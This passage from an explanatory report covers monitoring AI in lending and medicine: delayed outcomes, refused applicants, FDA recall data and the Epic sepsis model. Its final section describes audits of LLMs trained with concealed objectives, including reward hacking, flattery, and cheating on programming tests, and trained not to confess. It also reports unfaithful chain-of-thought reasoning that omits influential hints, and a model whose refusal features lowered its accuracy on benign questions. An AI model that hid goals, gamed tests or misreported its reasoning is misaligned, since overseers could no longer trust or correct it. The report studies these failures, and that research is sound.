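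The method suits tasks where an expert can supply a true label for a few recent cases, such as reading a medical scan. It is less useful to the lender, because the known and unknown outcomes have to come from the same period, and no expert can tell today whether a loan issued last week will default.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, because customers have to notice and report the charge, and can last years for a clinical prediction. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that received outcomes immediately and tracked the model's precision raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

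Little of the research on monitoring addresses how to do it with few or no outcome labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic papers and industry sources, classified the monitoring goals stated in those sources. Detecting a loss of performance made up 18.8% of the goals, while monitoring without outcome labels made up 2.5% and monitoring with only a few labels 0.8%.

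A lender can shorten the wait for default data by tracking an early sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment, but it has to keep checking that this sign still predicts defaults. If it started offering new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, missed first payments would almost disappear from its early figures, even though just as many borrowers might default later. A card company can do better by phoning a random sample of customers to ask whether they made a particular purchase. This takes staff time and bothers honest customers, but the company learns within days whether the purchases were genuine.

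Another remedy is to limit the damage a company can do before the outcomes arrive. The lender could use a new model for only 200 applicants in its first year and keep the old one for the rest. If the new model were worse, fewer people would suffer from its mistakes. But a smaller trial produces fewer outcomes, so the lender would take longer to find out whether it was worse.

### Refused applicants

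However long a lender waits, it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. At some lenders, this affects most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes 2012 data from the US lender LendingClub that covers 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 refused applications. The two sets of records aren't fully comparable. For example, refused applications show the amount requested, while the amount on an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department.

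*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good evidence on what such records leave out. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of the 1,967, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of borrowers approved in the usual way.

A lender that tests a new model only on its past borrowers will tend to overestimate the model's performance, because it has no repayment data on the applicants it refused. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, this kind of test predicted a default rate of 1.4% among the applicants the model approved, but the true rate was 21%. The same missing data prevents monitoring from detecting wrongful refusals.

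The most reliable remedy is to do what Monedo did and approve some applicants at random, but this is expensive. The hypothetical lender refuses 400 people in group B each year, of whom 60 would repay. If it approved 50 of the 400 at random, it would expect seven or eight to repay and the rest to default, which would increase the group's defaults by about 70%. It would learn that roughly 15% of refused applicants in group B would repay, give or take ten percentage points. Lending to these applicants could also harm them, since a default can damage their credit records for years. The lender could reduce the number of defaults by sampling only people just below its cut-off, but would then learn nothing about the others.

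*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes, among other approaches, a cheaper remedy that uses disagreement between decision-makers. If one loan officer approves more applicants than another, the extra loans show how some of the people the stricter officer refused would have behaved. This works only if both officers see similar applicants, and it gives no information about applicants every officer would refuse.

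Lenders can also estimate statistically whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of using refused applicants to train a better model, and five did worse overall than ignoring those applicants. The best, which was their own, reduced the share of bad loans among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. The researchers had more success in estimating how well an existing model worked. Their method gives each refused applicant a random outcome based on an estimated risk of default, calculates the model's performance, and averages the results over many repetitions. On a measure of performance that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of borrowers, it reduced the typical error from 0.12 to 0.01. However, the estimated risks often come from the lender's current model, and they may be wrong if that model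 has drifted.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic about reject inference. It re-examined records from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, with 169 of the accepted ones ending in default. It concludes that the data don't determine the difference between accepted and refused applicants that the method is supposed to correct for. As in the problem Garg and colleagues identified, different assumptions about the refused applicants can fit the same records. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model using reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of relevant cases that the model finds, collapses.

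### Predictions that change the outcome

A lender's predictions can affect whether people repay. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose the lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate, and the extra interest makes more borrowers default:

actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

If 6% of borrowers would default when the lender charges nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of predicted default raises the actual rate by 0.4 points through higher pricing, then a model that predicts 6% will see 8.4% default. The lender retrains the model on these results, so it predicts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%. Monitoring would now show perfectly accurate predictions, even though the lender's own pricing causes four of every ten defaults. If each predicted point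 added more than one point to the actual rate, defaults would keep climbing each time the lender retrained the model.

A useful model can also look inaccurate because people act on its predictions and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 borrowers as likely to default, and 50 of them would default without help. The lender lowers their monthly payments, and only 20 default. The records then show that 20% of the warnings came true, instead of 50%. If the lender retrains the model on those records, the model may stop flagging such borrowers, who will then lose the help. The same problem arises in Lipton's example of pneumonia patients with asthma.

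To separate the effect of a prediction from its accuracy, the lender can randomize its response for some borrowers. It could offer lower payments to a random half of the 100 and see how many of the other half default. This would probably cause about 15 preventable defaults. It could also vary interest rates at random, though this would lose some revenue and be somewhat unfair to similar borrowers who pay different rates. A simpler step is to record every action staff take in response to a prediction, so that an analyst can at least compare borrowers who received the same treatment. That comparison can still mislead if staff helped the borrowers they thought most likely to recover.

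### What practitioners told NIST

Monitoring problems extend well beyond credit models. The review by Rao and colleagues, published by NIST in March 2026, drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It focuses mainly on generative AI, but many of the problems also apply to older kinds of model. It divides monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples from the lender.

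| Category | What it measures | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Defaults among approved borrowers |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Delays in producing scores |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often loan officers overrule a score |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Applications with forged payslips |
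| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusal notices with missing reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Neighbourhoods that lose access to credit |

Workshop participants mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, including how to detect when a model has become "stale", but for compliance they were less sure what to measure. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research and produced the longest list of problems. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also asked how to monitor drift when people quickly act on what the monitoring finds, which is a practical version of performative prediction.

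Participants' most general complaint was that monitoring lacks trusted methods and standards. They wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. They said each use tends to need its own metrics, which makes it hard to build tools that many companies can share. Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, since the logs that reveal a fault may contain personal data. Monitoring is expensive, and companies struggle to hire people who can do it. Companies that find a problem have little incentive to report it.

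Rao and colleagues collected these views and didn't test any methods themselves. Some methods, such as the sequential tests described above, are mathematically guaranteed to limit false alarms, but this doesn't ensure that a company will detect a real decline in time to prevent much harm.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the review, lists how often to monitor a system as an open question. For the lender, this depends on what it measures. It could compare the incomes of new and past applicants every month at little cost. But a monthly check on defaults in group B would cover only 50 loans, so a rise from 10% to 12% would mean one extra default.

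## What has the monitoring of medical AI found?

Mandatory reports on medical AI have mostly described faults that are visible in a single patient, such as a wrong blood sugar reading or an alert that never arrived. Regulators can learn little from them about how often a model is wrong. The finding that a widely used sepsis prediction model missed two thirds of cases came from researchers with access to a hospital's own records. Regulators have supervised medical products after sale for longer than products in most other fields that use AI, so medicine's record is some of the best evidence on what a monitoring duty can achieve.

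### How the US supervises AI devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. Its public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to the AI company IntuitionLabs, but the FDA says the list is incomplete.

Nearly all of these devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this route doesn't require a prospective test, which follows new patients through their care. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective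 trials. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

AI models often need retraining, and a manufacturer would normally have to apply again before making a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original application and the FDA authorises them in advance, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). For example, a manufacturer might agree to retrain its lung-scan software on images from new scanners, provided each new version still found at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

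Such a plan settles in advance whether retraining counts as a significant change, which the EU's AI Act leaves open for the hypothetical lender. But it covers only the changes a manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts to treat older or sicker patients, the software may perform worse even though nobody has altered it.

Once a device is on the market, the FDA relies heavily on adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A manufacturer may also recall a device, which can mean taking it off the market or correcting it, for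 example with a software update.

### What the adverse-event reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Most of the reports on the machine described misidentified microbes, and the main complaint about the glucose monitor was incorrect readings.

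The products with the most reports may not be the worst. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as using an expired test cartridge. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that hadn't reached the intended staff.

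All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90% lacked the location and 22% lacked the date. The location matters because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Manufacturers sometimes asked the user for more information and got no reply.

The categories can also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths concerned people who used the glucose monitor, but neither attributed the death to the device. Another report recorded an injury after a heart analysis gave a patient a false negative result. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

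Better forms would fix some of this, but not a problem that Babic and colleagues identify. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, so a doctor who files reports one patient at a time has nothing to report. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and uselessness isn't normally a reportable event.

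The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably has the same weakness, because discrimination by the lender would also be visible only across many refusals.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. They also want results for different groups of patients. This would help with changes a manufacturer knows about, but many changes happen inside hospitals, and the manufacturer may never hear of them.

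### What recalls add

Lee and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all devices cleared through the same route. Twenty recalls had been unresolved for more than three years.

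Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly, but they call for more research. Larger companies might also be better at finding and reporting faults.

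A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of that gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical performance study and 3.7% with one. These estimates were uncertain enough that the true risks could be equal.

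One of those features was hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, which may partly explain why they found a stronger link. The difference also means that some recalls of "AI devices" probably had little to do with AI.

Ren and colleagues checked two sources of warnings: the MAUDE reports and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Their counts show how well the warnings matched the recalls.

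| Where a problem appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| US reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with a warning in both sources were far more likely to have been recalled, so it would make sense for regulators to combine the two sources. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching warning in either. The other 21 don't prove that the warnings worked, because the study counted all reports up to August 2024, including any that came after the recall.

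Recalls are also a poor measure of safety. A low recall rate can mean that devices are safe, or that their faults went unnoticed because manufacturers never checked. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing, or grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Britain may try something similar to expiring clearances. Draft guidance there would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

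### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays, that means about 180 alerts, 22 of them correct, and another 43 patients with sepsis who trigger no alert. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and missed by clinicians, judging by whether they received antibiotics in time.

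Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently, using hospitals' billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. A model can predict a billing code well without predicting the illness well, which is the problem of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

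Results varied widely in outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A common measure of such models is AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, although those hospitals arguably need a good warning system most.

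Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and hospitals can adjust the model using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running without raising alerts, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version performed better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

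The table shows what each health system would get if it set the alert to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of alerts that are correct | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

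A score of 14 would trigger an alert in Michigan but is far below Emory's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, so hospitals couldn't have learned from a national test where to set their alert thresholds.

The last column matters because the new model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that time without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's 60% falls to about 42%. Staff would also have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

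Alerts can also affect the records that researchers use to check them. The study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed noticeably since the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this. They didn't measure whether the new version saved lives.

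Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found faults in it. By then, 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### What a randomised trial can show

None of these studies can establish whether patients do better because of AI, but a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening comes much closer. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*). Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI group had no more false alarms than the usual-method group.

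Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the AI and chance differences. Suppose a clinic finds five cancers per 1,000 women one year, introduces AI and finds six the next. Its monitoring would show an improvement, but the women might have been older or the scanners better in the second year. In the trial, both groups attended over the same period, so such changes would have affected them equally.

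The trial also counted cancers that screening had missed, so the percentages above are shares of all the cancers found either at screening or before the next appointment was due. A clinic that tracked only the scans its software had flagged would never learn about the missed cancers, just as the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

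A hospital in another country would still have to check whether the software worked on its own scanners and patients, since Epic's model performed very differently at four health systems within one country. A trial also tests particular software in a particular period, and the manufacturer may since have used a change control plan to replace the version that did well.

Monitoring is also needed because a trial can miss rare faults. About 53,000 women in the trial had AI-supported screening. If a fault seriously harmed one woman in 100,000, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size. Among a million women, there would be about ten cases, which a good reporting system could pick up.

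### Who found the faults

The people who found each fault depended largely on whether it was visible in one case or only across many.

| Fault | Who found it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blood sugar readings and misidentified microbes | Users and manufacturers | Mandatory reports |
| Emergency alerts that didn't arrive | Users | Mandatory reports |
| A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases | Hospital researchers | Patient records |
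| Large differences in that model's accuracy between hospitals | Hospital researchers | Patient records |
| The concentration of recalls in the first year | University researchers | The FDA's public data |

Manufacturers also deserve some credit, since they attributed most of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' study to diagnostic or measurement errors. The study doesn't show how the manufacturers learned of those errors, so mandatory reports may have prompted some of the recalls.

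The reporting system can't fairly be blamed for everything it missed, because the FDA's rules don't cover every model in a hospital. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation. But even a strict duty to report each harmful malfunction might not have exposed the sepsis model's problems. Any model will sometimes give a low score to a patient who develops sepsis, so a doctor who sees one such case without an alert can't tell from it that the model performs poorly.

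The Michigan researchers could test the model because their hospital held both its scores and the patients' later diagnoses. Outsiders don't have the hypothetical lender's scores or its applicants' outcomes. A regulator also can't count on hospital researchers to volunteer for this work. The Michigan study came three years after Epic released the model, and a small hospital may have nobody with the time or training to do the same.

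### What the FDA has done since 2025

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests on past data aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked how companies and hospitals measure performance in real use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define a decline. These are basic questions, and the FDA had more than a thousand AI devices on its list when it asked them. The request proposed no new rules, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

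In August 2026 the FDA published a second discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), it raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat standard tests periodically, or have clinicians review samples of a device's output. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

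The case for the trade is that a trial before release can't cover the conditions in every hospital, and that a long wait for approval also harms patients who would benefit from earlier access. But patients would then depend on monitoring to catch what earlier tests had missed, and the FDA's current reports aren't good enough for that. Having clinicians review samples of output would improve monitoring, because the samples would include cases in which nobody had noticed a problem.

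The FDA has also hired ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Hospitals can join until March 2027, so the first findings probably won't appear soon. Unlike MAUDE, the project could reveal faults that can be seen only in data from many patients, provided that hospitals supply patient outcomes as well as the software's output.

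Someone also has to act on the findings. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene when a device fails before they introduce it. He also doubted that human review offers much protection by itself. If a hospital requires a clinician to look at every X-ray the software has read but doesn't check the clinicians' work, it won't know how often they catch a serious mistake.

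## Do these tools work on large language models?

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test for some kinds of bias than older models, but harder to explain and monitor. A tester can send an LLM thousands of applications that differ only in a name and count how often the decision changes. Researchers can find some mechanisms inside a model, but they can't yet show that a particular mechanism is absent. The reasons a model gives for a decision often leave out something that changed it.

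### One model, countless uses

Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its scorecard with an LLM that reads each application and recommends a decision. The scorecard used only two facts, so a regulator could check all four possible applicants. The LLM accepts any text, so there are far more possible applications to check. For a 100-word letter written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, and a test can cover only a tiny sample of them. Methods like SHAP also divide the score among a list of inputs, and it isn't obvious whether those inputs should be the letter's words, sentences or ideas.

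The lender may use the same model to summarise payslips, answer customers' questions and draft refusal notices. Summaries and conversations have no outcome label equivalent to a loan's repayment or default. Participants in NIST's workshops said that each use tends to need its own metrics, so the lender could need to monitor each one differently.

The lender may also have little control over changes to the model. In 2024, 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI, and 63% of those relied on systems from other companies, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). If a vendor replaces its model in June, a bias test from March describes a system that the lender no longer uses. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an audit of how five LLMs judge matched CVs, warns that conclusions about one model may not hold for another.

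### Looking inside the model

An LLM processes text in many layers of calculation, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the output.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the text from the model's activations. The lender could train one to predict an applicant's ethnicity. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

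A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features", chosen from many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. One feature might respond to late payments and another to mentions of a church. For a single prompt, an attribution graph then traces which features influenced which others on the way to the output. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour.

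These methods produce hypotheses, which researchers check by changing something inside the model. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy one component's activations from the first run into the second. The effect of component k is:

Δ(k) = F(second prompt, with k's activations from the first) − F(second prompt)

F measures the output, for example how strongly the model prefers "approve" to "refuse". Suppose F is 2 for an application with no late payment and −1 for the same application with one. If copying a component's activations from the first run into the second raises F from −1 to 1, that component seems to account for two of the three points by which the late payment lowers F.

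Such results depend on the researcher's choices. Lan and colleagues explain that choosing a different F can reverse the ranking of components, and that artificial prompts can put the model into states it would rarely reach in normal use. To show that a proposed circuit contains nothing unnecessary, researchers also have to remove its parts one at a time and check that the rest works less well without each one.

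Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a finding that researchers tested by intervening on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that harm-detection features interacted with a refusal feature, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, but the intervention is much better evidence than a feature's label because it changed the behaviour the researchers were trying to explain.

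### What audits with these methods have found

Researchers often test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. This was encouraging, but the experiment involved only one model, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

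Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

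| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the first words of its answer | 51.6% |
| Changing its activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examined the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more heavily not to confess, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With them, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but with three other tools it did so in 14 or 15.

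Sometimes the agent received good evidence but failed to use it. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An inspector who received a list of active features from the lender's model could easily make a similar mistake.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

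Another AI model then had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. This held for several predictor models. Karvonen and colleagues had helped to build two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

Their suggested explanation is that narrow training often leaves a planted behaviour visible as an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. The tools tended to reveal both the cause and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool's plain-English descriptions explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

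The comparison covered only tools that read activations, because changing the model's internals would have been close to running the edit itself. The lender should run the edit when it can. An investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2, and it would show directly whether removing a sentence from an application changed the decision. Tools that read activations would be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

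Two leading research groups have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems. The team had already reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating why models have misbehaved and looking for problems that models don't put into words.

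In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible and compare it with simpler methods. They cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. By that standard, the lender should have to show that examining its model's internals revealed a fault that a simpler test had missed.

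Lan and colleagues, whose 2026 paper calls for a standard way to audit findings about a model's internal workings, suggest some basic checks:

- test an explanation on new and deliberately altered inputs;
- report results on random or complete data, including the failures;
- run the method on a model with random weights, to see whether it still finds something;
- intervene on the model, and don't rely on correlations alone.

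Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications and criticisms at any time, and a way to trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. This would help a regulator see whether a company's evidence rested on a finding that others had since refuted. However, they say that nobody should rely on such a system until researchers have tested it in practice, and that passing a checklist wouldn't prove an explanation correct. If a law required "mechanistic evidence" today, each company would have to decide for itself what counted.

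### Why it is harder to show that a mechanism is absent

An auditor can show that the lender's model uses ethnicity by finding one mechanism that does so and changing decisions by intervening on it. But to show that the model doesn't use ethnicity, she would have to rule out every possible mechanism, on every kind of application.

Interpretability tools may reveal only part of what a model is doing. A probe can miss information that the model stores in a form the probe can't read. A feature that seems to represent a concept can sometimes stay inactive when the concept is present. Several circuits can also match the same behaviour equally well, according to work that Lan and colleagues cite, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. Even in Anthropic's successful example, about nine of the 129 answers were still wrong after the intervention.

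Tests on models with planted behaviours show that a clean audit is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor uses the best tool in *AuditBench*, which finds 58% of them. Even if she never flags a sound model, about 10% of the models she clears will have a fault. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, which would leave a fault in about 16% of the cleared models. Every model in the study had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditing agent would wrongly flag a sound one.

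Tests of behaviour can also miss differences inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals which influence hiring rates differed between demographic groups even when the models' behaviour didn't directly show this. An internal difference isn't discrimination if it never affects anyone, but a change in the job or the instructions might make it affect the model's decisions.

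If the lender instead changed the name on 1,000 applications and no decision changed, it could be 95% confident that changing the name would alter the decision on fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications. This would put a limit on one effect, for applications like the ones in the test, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores ethnicity. A regulator could repeat the test to check the result.

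### Does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of steps towards an answer. This looks like the explanation that a rejected applicant wants, and it takes no extra work to produce. To test whether it is faithful, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint influenced the model, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

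A model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which faithfulness was as low as 25% for some types of hint in the prompt. It also reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts that models produced before answering acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. If a lender's vendor kept the reasoning private, a loan officer who read only the answer would miss most of these admissions.

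Faithfulness rates depend on how researchers classify the models' reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two classification methods gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The rates also varied widely between model families, but every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect, for example in a final check of its answer. This is a good reason not to judge faithfulness by keywords. A hint could also prompt a sound argument that the model then follows. But the objection is weaker when the hint is an applicant's religion, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether religion changed the decision.

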